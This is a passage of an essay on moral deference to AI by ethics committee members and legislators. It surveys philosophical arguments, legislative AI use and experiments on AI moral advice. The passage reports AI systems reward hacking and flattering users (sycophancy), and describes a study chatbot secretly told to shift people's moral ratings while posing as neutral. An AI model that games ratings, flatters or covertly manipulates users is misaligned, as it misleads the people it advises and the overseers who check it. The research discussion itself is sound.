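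David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*. He argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, so deferring to an expert who is more likely to be right can be morally required. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) replies more modestly to Hills that relying on testimony may fall short of an ideal without being bad, and that ignoring reliable testimony would not bring anyone closer to understanding.

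In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), Sarah McGrath argues that unease about moral deference is a puzzle for moral realists. If there are moral facts, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and deferring to those people should seem no stranger than deferring to a geographer. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers the solution that moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

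These philosophers disagree about deference in general, but I doubt that any of their arguments would justify a member of the dementia panel voting today on the basis of an assistant's verdict alone. Hills would object that the member lacks the reasons behind the verdict. Sliwa herself holds that testimony is unreliable on controversial questions, moral or not, because another equally thoughtful friend might have given the opposite answer. Enoch's duty applies only if the assistant is more likely to be right than the member, and nobody has shown that it is. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that users should treat even a reliable system's output as one reason among their own. Lange would also withhold deference on questions outside the domain in which a system has proved itself, which rules out deference on advance consent because no system has proved itself there.

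Shared AI advice complicates Sliwa's point about controversy. Someone who asks several friends whether it is wrong to eat meat will hear conflicting answers and learn that the question is disputed. A member who asks several AI assistants about advance consent may hear the same answer each time. The question would still be controversial, but she would not hear the disagreement that usually shows this.

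Most of these authors would let the member use an assistant's reasons rather than its verdict. Hills says that a virtuous person will take advice and talk problems through, since doing so exercises her understanding. Landes, Francis and Everett make the same distinction for language models in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. They say that being convinced by the reasons can help users grow morally, while deferring can prevent or even reverse that growth. Before she votes, a member could test whether she has the abilities Hills describes by closing the assistant, explaining the point in her own words and applying it to a slightly different protocol.

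### Would a better machine settle the matter?

If an assistant somehow proved more reliable on moral questions than any committee, the arguments about omissions, repeated sources and clever falsehoods would lose most of their force, because they are all about accuracy. Enoch's duty would then be a reason to follow the assistant. The legitimacy argument would be unaffected. On that argument, people bound by a decision are owed the judgment of someone who can answer for it, even if a machine would judge better.

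Academic publishing already has a rule about where work comes from. Earp (2025), in *Doing ethics with AI*, notes that most major medical and bioethics publishers refuse to recognise language models as authors, partly because a model cannot take responsibility for what it produces. The quality of the manuscript would not change that. Keith Dowding, of the Australian National University, thinks society should accept the advice of public agencies on ethics, but denies that their authority comes from anyone's superior moral knowledge. If he is right, such knowledge would not be enough to give a machine authority either.

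Howell rejects a simpler explanation of what is wrong with moral deference, that the person who defers isn't doing her job. A surgeon who arrives with a textbook, or a physicist who accepts a colleague's solution without checking it, falls short in this way. Howell finds the explanation inadequate for people in general, because someone who doubts his own moral judgment can fairly say that he never agreed to be a deep moral thinker. Committee members and legislators, however, have agreed to take on that role. Fileva gives a closer example in a footnote. When a journal asks for two referees' verdicts on a manuscript, a qualified referee should not simply adopt the other's verdict, even if the other is the better judge.

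Fileva's own theory is that moral judgment is a shared form of government in which every capable adult has a duty to take part. She defends it partly on grounds of accuracy, because she thinks a community is more likely to find the moral truth if it consults everyone. A sufficiently good machine would undercut that argument. She also argues that a life of deference lacks dignity, quoting the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who trusted his employer's judgment for decades and cannot even say that he made his own mistakes. The machine's accuracy doesn't affect this second argument. Fileva adds that early-stage Alzheimer's does not disqualify anyone from taking part, which would give the people the dementia policy will bind a claim to be heard by the panel.

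The legitimacy argument and the accuracy argument would restrict different uses of AI. Suppose all eleven members read the same AI-written argument, understand it and can defend it when a patient's daughter questions them. The panel has done what legitimacy requires, although it may well have missed an objection that the assistant left out. Now suppose the members adopt the superior machine's verdict but cannot explain it. They have probably made the right decision, but they cannot tell the daughter why her mother must keep to a signature she no longer remembers. The legitimacy argument therefore rules out votes that members can explain only by citing the assistant, and decision letters whose reasons no member holds. It allows AI to draft a letter that the members then adopt as their own, much as a legislator may deliver a speech that her staff wrote and answer for it at the next election.

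Ethics committees are not in a strong position to make this argument for themselves. Nobody elects them, and because they do not publish their decisions, the public has little chance to hold members to their reasons. Also, if the machine were better, a panel that insisted on its own judgment would sometimes expose patients to harm the machine would have prevented. Those patients might care more about the harm than about who was accountable for the decision.

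As a compromise, a legislature could authorise committees to follow a well-tested system on specified questions, and answer to voters for that choice. This seems acceptable to me for routine matters, such as whether a consent form is readable. But on advance consent, the daughter who asked why her mother should be held to her signature would instead be told why the legislature trusted the system.

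## Which reviewers already consult AI, and for what?

*Development of Application-Specific Large Language Models to Facilitate Research Ethics Review* (Porsdam Mann, Seah and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each ethics committee its own AI model for the routine side of review. Developers would start from a general model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Meta's Llama, and train it further on research ethics literature and on the committee's past applications, decision letters and minutes. The model could also look up current laws and local policies while it answers.

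The AI system would screen applications for gaps and contradictions before members see them, write a preliminary analysis, check for consistency, and help members make decisions. People would still make the difficult judgments and final decisions.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues are trying to fix a review process they describe as slow, opaque and inconsistent. Some studies go to a full board while very similar ones get a lighter review or an exemption. Committees often have no searchable record of their past decisions, so they cannot easily treat similar cases the same way.

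A model trained on local decisions would differ somewhat from the assistant that everyone else uses, so two hospitals' committees might be less likely to make the same mistake. But each committee would become more likely to repeat its own mistakes. Suppose the dementia panel has only dealt with adults who kept their mental capacity. In its past cases, a signature will have been enough to establish consent, so the new policy could pass a check for consistency with past practice.

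Under the proposal, such models would also handle both pre-submission checks and initial reviews. If one model did both, a research group could revise its application until the committee's model flagged no problems, and the committee would learn very little from the model's approval.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues acknowledge another risk, that members may engage less with a proposal if they believe an AI system has done most of the hard work, and may gradually lose their ethical skills. The published version of the paper, *Chat-IRB?* (2025), calls for pilot studies to test whether the approach works.

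### What models notice in a protocol

*Exploring ethical considerations in medical research* (*PLOS ONE*, 2025) tested ChatGPT 3.5 on the ethical issues in hypothetical studies on people, and experts checked its answers. Its answers covered informed consent for people with dementia or mental illness, the invasiveness of procedures, and the side effects of drugs used outside their approved purpose. They were weaker on broader ethical issues and on psychological matters, for which the model could not suggest specific measures.

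ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, so what it missed is a poor guide to what current models miss. But Porsdam Mann and colleagues describe an early test with a similar result. Four general models each found several of the ethical issues in each of seven case studies, but there were also important omissions.

The *PLOS ONE* researchers wanted to widen the range of opinions on committees that cannot afford more members. Adding an AI model makes sense for a single committee, which gains a perspective it lacked. But if a hundred committees add the same model, they all gain the same perspective, and the committees reviewing a study at twenty hospitals could all miss the same problem.

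Both papers recommend that people check the model's work. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment* explains why that may not be enough, using the example of triage, in which a model helps to sort applications for review. A model cannot observe whether a study respects its participants, so it has to rely on observable proxies for respect. One might be simple language in the consent form. But a simply worded form can still fail to mention what will happen to a patient who resists.

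Human reviewers should be able to close this gap, since they can imagine what a procedure is like for the patient and judge what is likely to cause harm. But according to the paper, involving them brings four new problems: sycophancy, over-reliance, hallucination (where the model makes up facts), and reward hacking (where a model learns to earn good ratings without doing the work the ratings should measure). For instance, a triage model trained on reviewers' corrections might learn which write-ups reviewers tend to accept and produce those for safe and risky studies alike.

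The paper's argument is conceptual, and its example of reward hacking applies only to a system that keeps learning from its reviewers. The other three problems can still arise when a member asks a standard assistant about one protocol. The paper calls for human reviewers who can recognise these failures, and it discusses remedies such as tying a model's answers to source documents and making models argue opposite sides.

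Proposals and tests don't show how many committee members already consult an AI assistant. The title of Kusterbeck's 2025 article on review boards, which includes the words "and Soon, IRBs", places their use of AI in the near future. But a member can paste a protocol into a chatbot at home without telling anyone, and the minutes would not record it. Some members probably do this, as do some of the ethicists whom committees consult, but that is a guess. Publishers' rules against listing a model as an author suggest that some ethicists write with AI, but don't show how many do or whether they also ask it what to conclude.

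### Legislators and their staff

Legislators' use of AI is better documented, because some of them announced it. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) lists three examples. In 2023, Clyde Vanel, a member of the New York Assembly, used an AI model to research and draft a bill on tenants' access to their rental agreements. The same year, Ro Khanna, a member of the US House of Representatives, said he had drafted parts of federal legislation with ChatGPT. In 2024, Alexander Kolodin, a state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT for part of a bill on political deepfakes.

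Pluribus News (2025) reported that 44% of state legislative staff said they used AI tools in their work, up from 20% a year earlier, and that most states had no official policy on it. A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2024) found people using ChatGPT for citations, talking points and summaries of bill reports. The survey also listed transcription software and grammar checkers, so the increase in AI use doesn't necessarily mean that more staff ask AI for opinions.

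The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of 183 national parliaments, reports in *Implementing AI in parliaments* that 88% of parliaments now use AI, according to preliminary data for its 2026 survey. The final survey covers 118 parliaments and chambers in 89 countries. This figure needs the same caution as the earlier ones, because a parliament that only transcribes its debates with AI could presumably answer yes. The IPU also finds that members and staff often use AI informally and without declaring it, turning to tools their parliament has not approved, which is more worrying for moral review.

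*Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation that appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer, gives the most detailed account of individual use. Reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. While working on a housing bill that later passed, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about public health insurance on long drives and compares it to talking to an expert. One aide writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee also asked AI which witnesses to call to a hearing and used it to help prepare questions for them.

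That last example matters for moral review because whoever picks the witnesses also picks many of the objections that legislators will hear. If an assistant proposes two neurologists and a patient advocate for a hearing on dementia research, nobody may think to invite a nurse who has seen patients pull away from the needle.

Offices that would never confer with each other may also be consulting the same AI system. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences, about half of which are in use, and staff of both parties have access. But offices can choose other systems. Representative Anna Paulina Luna told the Post that she prefers Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, while one of her staff prefers Claude. The staffer's preference became public when he pasted a summary of a defence amendment into the official record with the words "Claude responded" still in it. Luna said she had not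 used AI for the amendment itself.

### AI-written bills and the lawyers who check them

Before a bill reaches the House floor, it usually passes through the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. In August 2026 Politico reported, from interviews with eight current and former officials, that congressional staff and outside groups were sending the office bills they had written with Claude and ChatGPT. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) compared the report with the office's testimony. One person who had advised the office said its lawyers spend longer fixing such bills than writing them from scratch would take.

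Requests to the office have risen less than "swamping" suggests. Over 13 months they rose 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239. The 72% rise Politico cited compares only the first 60 days of the current Congress with the same period in the previous one. AI may still be adding to the work by making each request take longer, and Warren Burke, who heads the office, testified in March that it was bracing for that. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that either chamber had voted on.

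Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, told Politico that AI struggles to tell whether a bill should create a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. The choice affects who benefits. A deduction is usually worth more to a high earner, who pays a higher tax rate, while a fixed credit is worth the same to everyone who owes at least that much tax. Another source described bills that define "state" as the fifty states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. A legislator who decides to help poor families but leaves the wording to an AI assistant may therefore be leaving part of the moral decision to it as well.

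For now, the lawyers who check these bills are causally independent of the assistants that wrote them. Charlotte Lee, who helped design one of the office's software tools, complained to Politico that members and interest groups can write with AI while the office's lawyers can't use commercially available AI. She has a point about efficiency, but the restriction also makes it unlikely that the lawyers will miss an error because their own assistant made it too. The office is now testing Copilot for tasks such as legal research, which could weaken this protection a little. In any case, its lawyers check whether a bill does what its sponsor wants and don't judge whether that aim is right.

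### "I asked Gemini"

President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea used an assistant more openly than any of these legislators. In October 2026, the head of a new investigative agency attended a Cabinet meeting at his request. Heads of such agencies had customarily stayed away, and the opposition objected that this one might have to investigate the president or his government. Yi (2026) reports in *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* that Lee then posted answers from Google's assistant on X under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to Gemini, the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places the agency under the president's authority.

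His opponents then asked Gemini themselves. Kim Jae-won, of the main opposition party, cited a warning from Gemini that the chief's attendance could make the agency look less independent. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, asked about the president's suspended criminal trials and reported that Gemini's answer was to resume them. Another opposition politician asked why the country shouldn't replace the president with Gemini.

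The answers about the Cabinet are less contradictory than they sound, because the law may well put the agency under the president and it may still be unwise for its chief to attend his meetings. President Lee's office said that he had only checked legal facts, but Gemini's answer went beyond what the Act says. Lee Ji-an (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, quotes the posted answer as calling the other side's position "sophistry", which is a judgment about an argument. Critics also said in the newspaper, in effect, that a president with a legal question should get an official legal opinion instead of consulting a private company's chatbot.

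Both sides in this episode consulted Gemini, and each got support for the position it already held. At first sight, this counts against the worry that a shared adviser makes people agree. Na Kyung-won, another opposition lawmaker, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", but biased questions could equally explain the answers his opponents got. Chance may also have played a part. *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (Han, 2026) cites researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who note that chatbots can respond differently to identical questions.

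Unlike party politicians, ethics committee members usually haven't taken a public side before they consult an AI. Their questions, and the answers they get, are therefore likely to be more neutral and more alike. We can't learn much from the Korean case about whether committee members would converge, but it does show why an assistant's support is weak evidence when the person citing it chose the question.

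It is also unclear whether Gemini influenced anyone's judgment. Since January, Lee had wanted agency chiefs at Cabinet meetings, and he said he cited Gemini to expose errors in the criticism, not because he lacked an answer. If so, he used the assistant to defend a decision he had already made.

### How much judgment each use hands over

A legislator who asks an AI for a list of other states' laws hands over much less judgment than one who asks it how to vote. The table lists five uses, ordered from the least judgment handed over to the most.

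| Use | What the assistant decides | Documented example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Where to look | A South Dakota senator asks ChatGPT how other states regulate a subject |
| Summary | Which points deserve a mention | State legislative staff summarise bill reports |
| Drafting | The exact terms, such as who qualifies | Vanel, Khanna and Kolodin draft parts of bills |
| Argument | Which reasons to give | Lee posts Gemini's case against his critics |
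| Verdict | What to conclude | Yoon cites Gemini's view that attendance is inappropriate |

Amber Hulse, the South Dakota senator, told News From The States that she did such fifty-state comparisons by hand as a law student. Her research helped a colleague amend his bill, which the legislature then rejected on policy grounds. The assistant can still mislead her if it invents or overlooks a law, but she can look up each statute it names.

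Summaries are harder to check, because the reader has to read the original to discover what is missing. They may also be poor. The Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral briefings for Congress, tested AI on summarising bills. Its director testified in June 2026 that less than 3% of the results met its standards, according to FedScoop (2026). She asked for money to move to more specialised models, so the low figure may be due as much to the tools the service could afford as to the limits of AI in general. The service's standards are also probably stricter than a hurried legislator's.

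The table therefore does not rank these uses by danger. A reviewer who asks for arguments delegates more judgment than one who asks for a summary, but she can at least see the arguments and test them.

Some uses are also higher in the order than their names suggest. Triage can amount to almost a verdict, though it sounds clerical. If a model marks the dementia study as low risk and a busy administrator accepts the rating, the full committee may never discuss the study. "Decision support", the last of the four jobs that Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose, could mean anything from finding a precedent to recommending approval.

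The evidence is strongest for uses that delegate the least judgment to AI. Lawmakers and staff have openly described using it for retrieval, summaries and drafting. The Korean politicians and the subcommittee that used AI to write hearing questions are examples of using it for argument. Yoon and Jang asked for verdicts, or at least reported receiving them, but both used the answers to attack an opponent. None of the politicians in these reports admitted to changing their mind because an assistant told them to, but people have little reason to volunteer that. One congressional staffer told Politico that even ordinary AI use still feels taboo.

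Vendors' statements are weak evidence of who uses AI. FiscalNote sells an AI tool that helps draft bills and predicts whether they will pass. According to Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, the company claims clients in all three branches of the US federal government but has not disclosed which bodies use the tool.

AI can also supply arguments to a reviewer who never uses a chatbot. Public bodies often invite comments on a proposal before they decide, and anyone can ask an AI assistant to write one. Suppose two hundred people who sincerely support the dementia policy do this. Their comments might contain only three or four distinct reasons, slightly reworded, and the reviewer would have the AI's arguments in her file under two hundred names before the review began. Outside groups already send AI-written bills to Congress, and a comment takes much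 less effort than a bill.

### Where parliaments have tried to draw a line

In July 2024, the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, published what it called the first guidelines on AI for parliaments. The guidelines drew on a working group of more than 20 scholars and practitioners and covered human autonomy, privacy, oversight and training. The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU) published its own guidelines that December, recommending small pilot projects, transparency and "robust human oversight". It also warned parliaments not to let AI disrupt "the essential human elements of political discourse and decision-making".

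The IPU's page on human autonomy and oversight describes three kinds of supervision. With a "human in the loop", a person mediates every decision the system makes. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene during development and monitor the system once it is running. "Human in command" is broader and includes considering the system's effects on society and law. For generative AI, the IPU advises checking the output more often and training the staff who check it. It also wants a named person or body to have the power to withdraw a system that fails the parliament's standards.

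These rules make sense for a system that a parliament buys and runs, but they fit a private conversation with a chatbot less well. A legislator who asks an assistant how to vote and follows its advice would still count as a human in the loop because she casts the vote herself, even if she gave the question no thought.

The US House has a similar gap. Its guidance forbids staff to put constituents' information into a chatbot or let AI finalise legislation. A person must make the last edit, but changing a comma would be enough. Enforcement also seems weak. Nobody the Post interviewed knew of either chamber disciplining anyone for breaking its AI rules, and most staff said they didn't know what the rules were. Individual offices can be stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin lets her staff use AI to speed up their work but not to produce final products such as speeches, and her office makes unannounced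 checks.

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to go further by amending the state constitution. NPR reports that she plans to introduce an amendment on 7 December 2026 that would forbid AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. It would become part of Article IV, which covers the legislature's powers. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in both the Assembly and the state Senate, and then approval from voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because she wants the public to have the final say.

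The amendment would still let legislators use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, and would not ban it outright from drafting. Under a rule like this, Vanel, Khanna and Kolodin would probably have done nothing wrong, as long as they decided for themselves what their bills should do. Krell is right to focus on who made the judgment, because independent review depends on that, and a legislator can judge a text well without having written it.

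Ryan Calo, a legal scholar at the University of Washington, told NPR that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Another legal scholar NPR interviewed, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania, worried that they might stop thinking problems through, but added that AI could reduce human mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking.

Calo objects that the amendment is imprecise, because a restriction on AI has to specify which tools are banned and who is banned from using them. Precision matters a great deal here because a law would be invalid if AI turned out to have replaced human decision-making in its creation. Krell did not explain who would determine that or how.

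That could be hard. An ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly. Suppose AI drafts a bill on advance consent, the sponsor studies it carefully and agrees with it, and it passes with exactly 41 votes. Fifteen of those members voted for it only because an AI assistant recommended it, and the other 26 made up their own minds. Krell's description doesn't make clear whether this law would stand.

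A court would also struggle to find out what the fifteen had done, because deferring to AI leaves no trace in the text of a bill. Drafting with AI sometimes does leave traces, like the words in Luna's summary, but the amendment would allow drafting. The court would need a member to admit that she had deferred, and she would know that her admission could lead it to strike down the law she voted for.

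## Do people take over the moral judgments that AI gives them?

A court would struggle to find out which legislators had deferred to an AI assistant, and the legislators might not know themselves. Experiments can come closer to showing whether people defer. If researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give the groups opposite advice on the same moral question, a large difference between their answers almost certainly comes from the advice.

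### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an experiment from December 2022, within a month of ChatGPT's release. The researchers asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers argued for the sacrifice and others against it. The researchers kept three of each, and each participant read one before judging a trolley problem.

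In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a track where it will kill one. In the other, someone can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people accept switching the track but reject pushing the stranger. Some participants read advice attributed to ChatGPT, while others read the same advice attributed to an unnamed "moral advisor".

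The advice changed answers to both versions. In the bridge version, 63% of people thought pushing was right when ChatGPT advised it, compared with 25% when ChatGPT advised against it. When the advice seemed to come from the moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. ChatGPT's name may have weakened the advice a little, but the difference between the two sources narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

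These figures cover only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could say afterwards both who had advised them and what the advice was. The effect might be smaller on people who skim an answer and forget it, but a committee member who deliberately asks an assistant a question will usually remember the reply.

Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. That figure could be accurate, so it does not by itself prove that participants were deceiving themselves. Suppose 44% of people would have approved of pushing the stranger without advice. Then ChatGPT's advice to push changed the answers of 19% of one group, its advice not to push changed the answers of 19% of the other, and 81% would have answered the same anyway.

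Participants' guesses about what they would have said without the advice are better evidence. If they had been able to discount its influence, these guesses would have been about the same whichever advice they read. But the guesses also leaned towards the advice, and in three of four comparisons the effect was no smaller than in the real answers, so many of the people who changed their minds evidently didn't know they had.

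They also thought they were harder to influence than other people. Only 67% said that other participants would have made the same judgment without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others. A committee chair who asks members whether an assistant swayed them should therefore expect that some who sincerely say no will be wrong.

People are easy to sway on trolley problems because few have settled views on them. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran two further studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice again influenced people about as much as an expert's, but not on every decision, and choices based on negative emotions were especially resistant. People with a strong fear of making the wrong decision were more likely to follow either adviser, while trust in AI made no difference. If that holds for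 committees, a conscientious member who fears approving a harmful study may be easier to sway than a colleague who worries less.

### Advice with and without reasons

Most philosophers who write about moral deference would let a reviewer use an assistant's reasons, as long as she doesn't simply adopt its verdict. This distinction is most useful if the reasons, rather than the verdict, persuade her. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether they do.

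The experiment used one ChatGPT answer for pushing the stranger and one against, plus a copy of each without the sentences that gave reasons. Each participant read one of these four texts. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a moral adviser. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who could identify their adviser and the advice. The table gives the percentage who thought pushing was right.

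| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Moral adviser, with reasons | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser, without reasons | 78% | 19% | 59 |

The gap was slightly narrower with reasons than without them for both advisers, though none of the differences between the four kinds of advice was statistically significant. If the reasons were what persuaded people, the gap would have been much wider with them.

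Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it included an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than when it didn't (3.29), but the argument didn't make them more likely to follow the advice.

The people who followed the advice also rated the same text as more plausible when they believed ChatGPT, rather than a moral adviser, had written it, even though they gave ChatGPT less moral authority. In the version with reasons, the ratings were 4.31 for ChatGPT and 3.79 for the moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues think this is rationalisation. On their account, a dilemma is unpleasant and any advice offers a way out, so people take the advice first and justify doing so afterwards. If they can't cite the adviser's authority, they cite the quality of its argument. This fits the data, but the plausibility ratings may have a simpler explanation. The experiment took place in May 2023,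 when some participants may just have been impressed that a chatbot could argue at all.

A reviewer who says an assistant's reasons convinced her may be mistaken. She may have read the verdict, accepted it and only then found the reasons persuasive. The test from Hills's account of moral understanding is whether she can apply the reasons to a slightly different protocol. This is more informative than asking what convinced her, because it doesn't rely on her memory of how she made up her mind.

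I would not conclude from this experiment that reasons make no difference in general. Both sides of the bridge problem are easy to argue, and someone who reads only that pushing is right can immediately supply the reason that five lives are more than one. Deleting ChatGPT's argument therefore removed little that participants couldn't have thought of themselves. But members of the dementia panel might not think of the patient who pulls away from a needle she once agreed to, so an assistant that mentions her would give them something new to consider.

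### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

Having a conversation with an assistant is closer to ordinary use than reading a transcript is. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people recruited at the University of Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, talked to a chatbot for five minutes at a time. They first rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler.

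For four of the acts, the chatbot had secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It tried to make her more lenient if she had rated the act above 5, and stricter if she had rated it below 5. It was also instructed to present itself as neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, a second chatbot made small talk about neutral subjects, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

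Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had tried to lower fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation, and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The ratings it had tried to raise rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67, but this result comes from only 26 people, because the others had given no rating low enough. Ratings of the acts in the small-talk condition hardly changed.

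Participants also judged how severely each wrongdoer deserved to be punished, but the chatbot's influence on these judgments was weak and inconsistent. People who came to see an act as less wrong did not reliably want a lighter penalty. Similarly, a reviewer's moral attitude might shift without changing her vote.

Some of the lasting leniency might have occurred without the chatbot, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. By the follow-up, ratings had also fallen after small talk for acts that started above 5. This tendency can't explain the immediate effect, because ratings of acts with similar starting points did not change right after small talk.

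The small talk also never touched on the acts. People might soften a harsh judgment after thinking about it for five minutes, no matter who they are talking to. The study would have been more convincing if the second chatbot had discussed the acts without trying to persuade anyone.

Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants were unaware of the influence. This is indirect evidence at best, since someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it. Teng and colleagues also suggest that AI persuasion may last longer than human influence, citing earlier work in which conformity to other people's opinions faded within three days. But their study had no human persuader, and the effect of a five-minute argument might outlast conformity whether a person or an AI makes the argument.

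A larger study, *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), also found effects after two weeks. Each of its 124 participants discussed twenty dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from overall consequences. Participants moved towards their own chatbot's way of reasoning. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and 0.98 in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same twenty dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, although the researchers think two weeks is long enough to limit this.

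In a second experiment, 274 people judged the dilemmas alone or with one of the two chatbots, then rated eleven proposed laws. In the analysis, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's leaning towards rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the laws. These included legal euthanasia, freedom of abortion, firearm restrictions and the death penalty, so the effect was not a shift to the political left or right. Lyu and colleagues explain the effect as reluctance to endorse any change that might violate a moral value. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no consistent effect on people's views of the laws, perhaps because people disagree about the laws' consequences.

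This analysis assumes that the change in moral leaning caused the change in votes, which the experiment could not test directly. If that assumption holds, a legislator who talks through abstract dilemmas with a rule-minded assistant could become less willing to support a bill on assisted dying, yet could truthfully say that she never asked an AI about the bill.

Both studies show what a chatbot can do when someone has told it to take a side. The standard products a member might consult usually have no such instructions. If a member did use a slanted assistant, a warning might not be enough. Teng and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted the attitudes of people who knew about the bias.

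### An ordinary assistant and real money

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave no instructions to persuade and used a more recent model, ChatGPT-5.5. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Before deciding, some discussed the question with the model, some with another participant, and some had no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

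People who talked to the AI gave an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, even though participants rated the AI as considerably more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. The result is evidence against a large effect on generosity, but the study was too small to rule out a modest one, such as the £4.60 gap between AI advice and no advice.

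This well-regarded advice may have changed so little because the AI was sycophantic. It affirmed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. Most people therefore heard little that could have changed their minds. In the trolley experiments, by contrast, the researchers assigned the advice at random, so it often contradicted what a participant would otherwise have thought.

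The model's advice depended heavily on the person it was talking to. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly, twenty times, how it would split the £97, it gave all of it to charity every time. In the conversations where it recommended an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers recommended.

That complicates the evidence that models share moral preferences, because most of it comes from asking models questions without including a user's opinion. Even if every member of the dementia panel used a model with the same strong view on advance consent, each might get back a milder version of her own opinion.

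### Does AI advice bring people closer together?

An average donation cannot show whether people who began with opposite views ended up closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in a much larger experiment, reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. About 1,500 Americans each did ten of thirty decision tasks, such as investing savings, forecasting a company's earnings and sharing money with a stranger. For each task, they said which way they were leaning, then either chose straight away or first discussed the decision with an AI for up to four minutes.

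The AI, which was either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was already leaning. When the researchers described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that the advice would push participants further apart, making cautious investors more cautious and bold ones bolder.

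AI advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, although experts had predicted that it would push them further apart. Without the advice, their final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. The advice narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and people on both sides moved by similar amounts. The experts' mistake is a little less striking because, as Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge, the survey had drawn their attention to sycophancy just before they made their predictions.

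The narrowing did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks. Eight of the thirty tasks counted as moral, including redistributing a prize between a winner and a loser, contributing to a common fund and putting a price on a cure for a disease. These are moral choices, but they mostly involve setting an amount of money, which people can easily move a little towards the other side's position, whereas a reviewer voting on advance consent can only approve or reject it. The paper also warns that sycophancy might have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity.

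Conlon and Schwardmann then made the AI more sycophantic by telling it to help participants feel confident about the way they were leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore works against convergence, as the experts assumed, but in the ordinary version other effects of the conversation outweighed it. Ordinary products resemble that version more than the sycophantic one. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of them favoured the user's side, but none as strongly as the sycophantic version. Participants also found the sycophantic version slightly less useful, so companies may have little reason to make their assistants more flattering than they already are.

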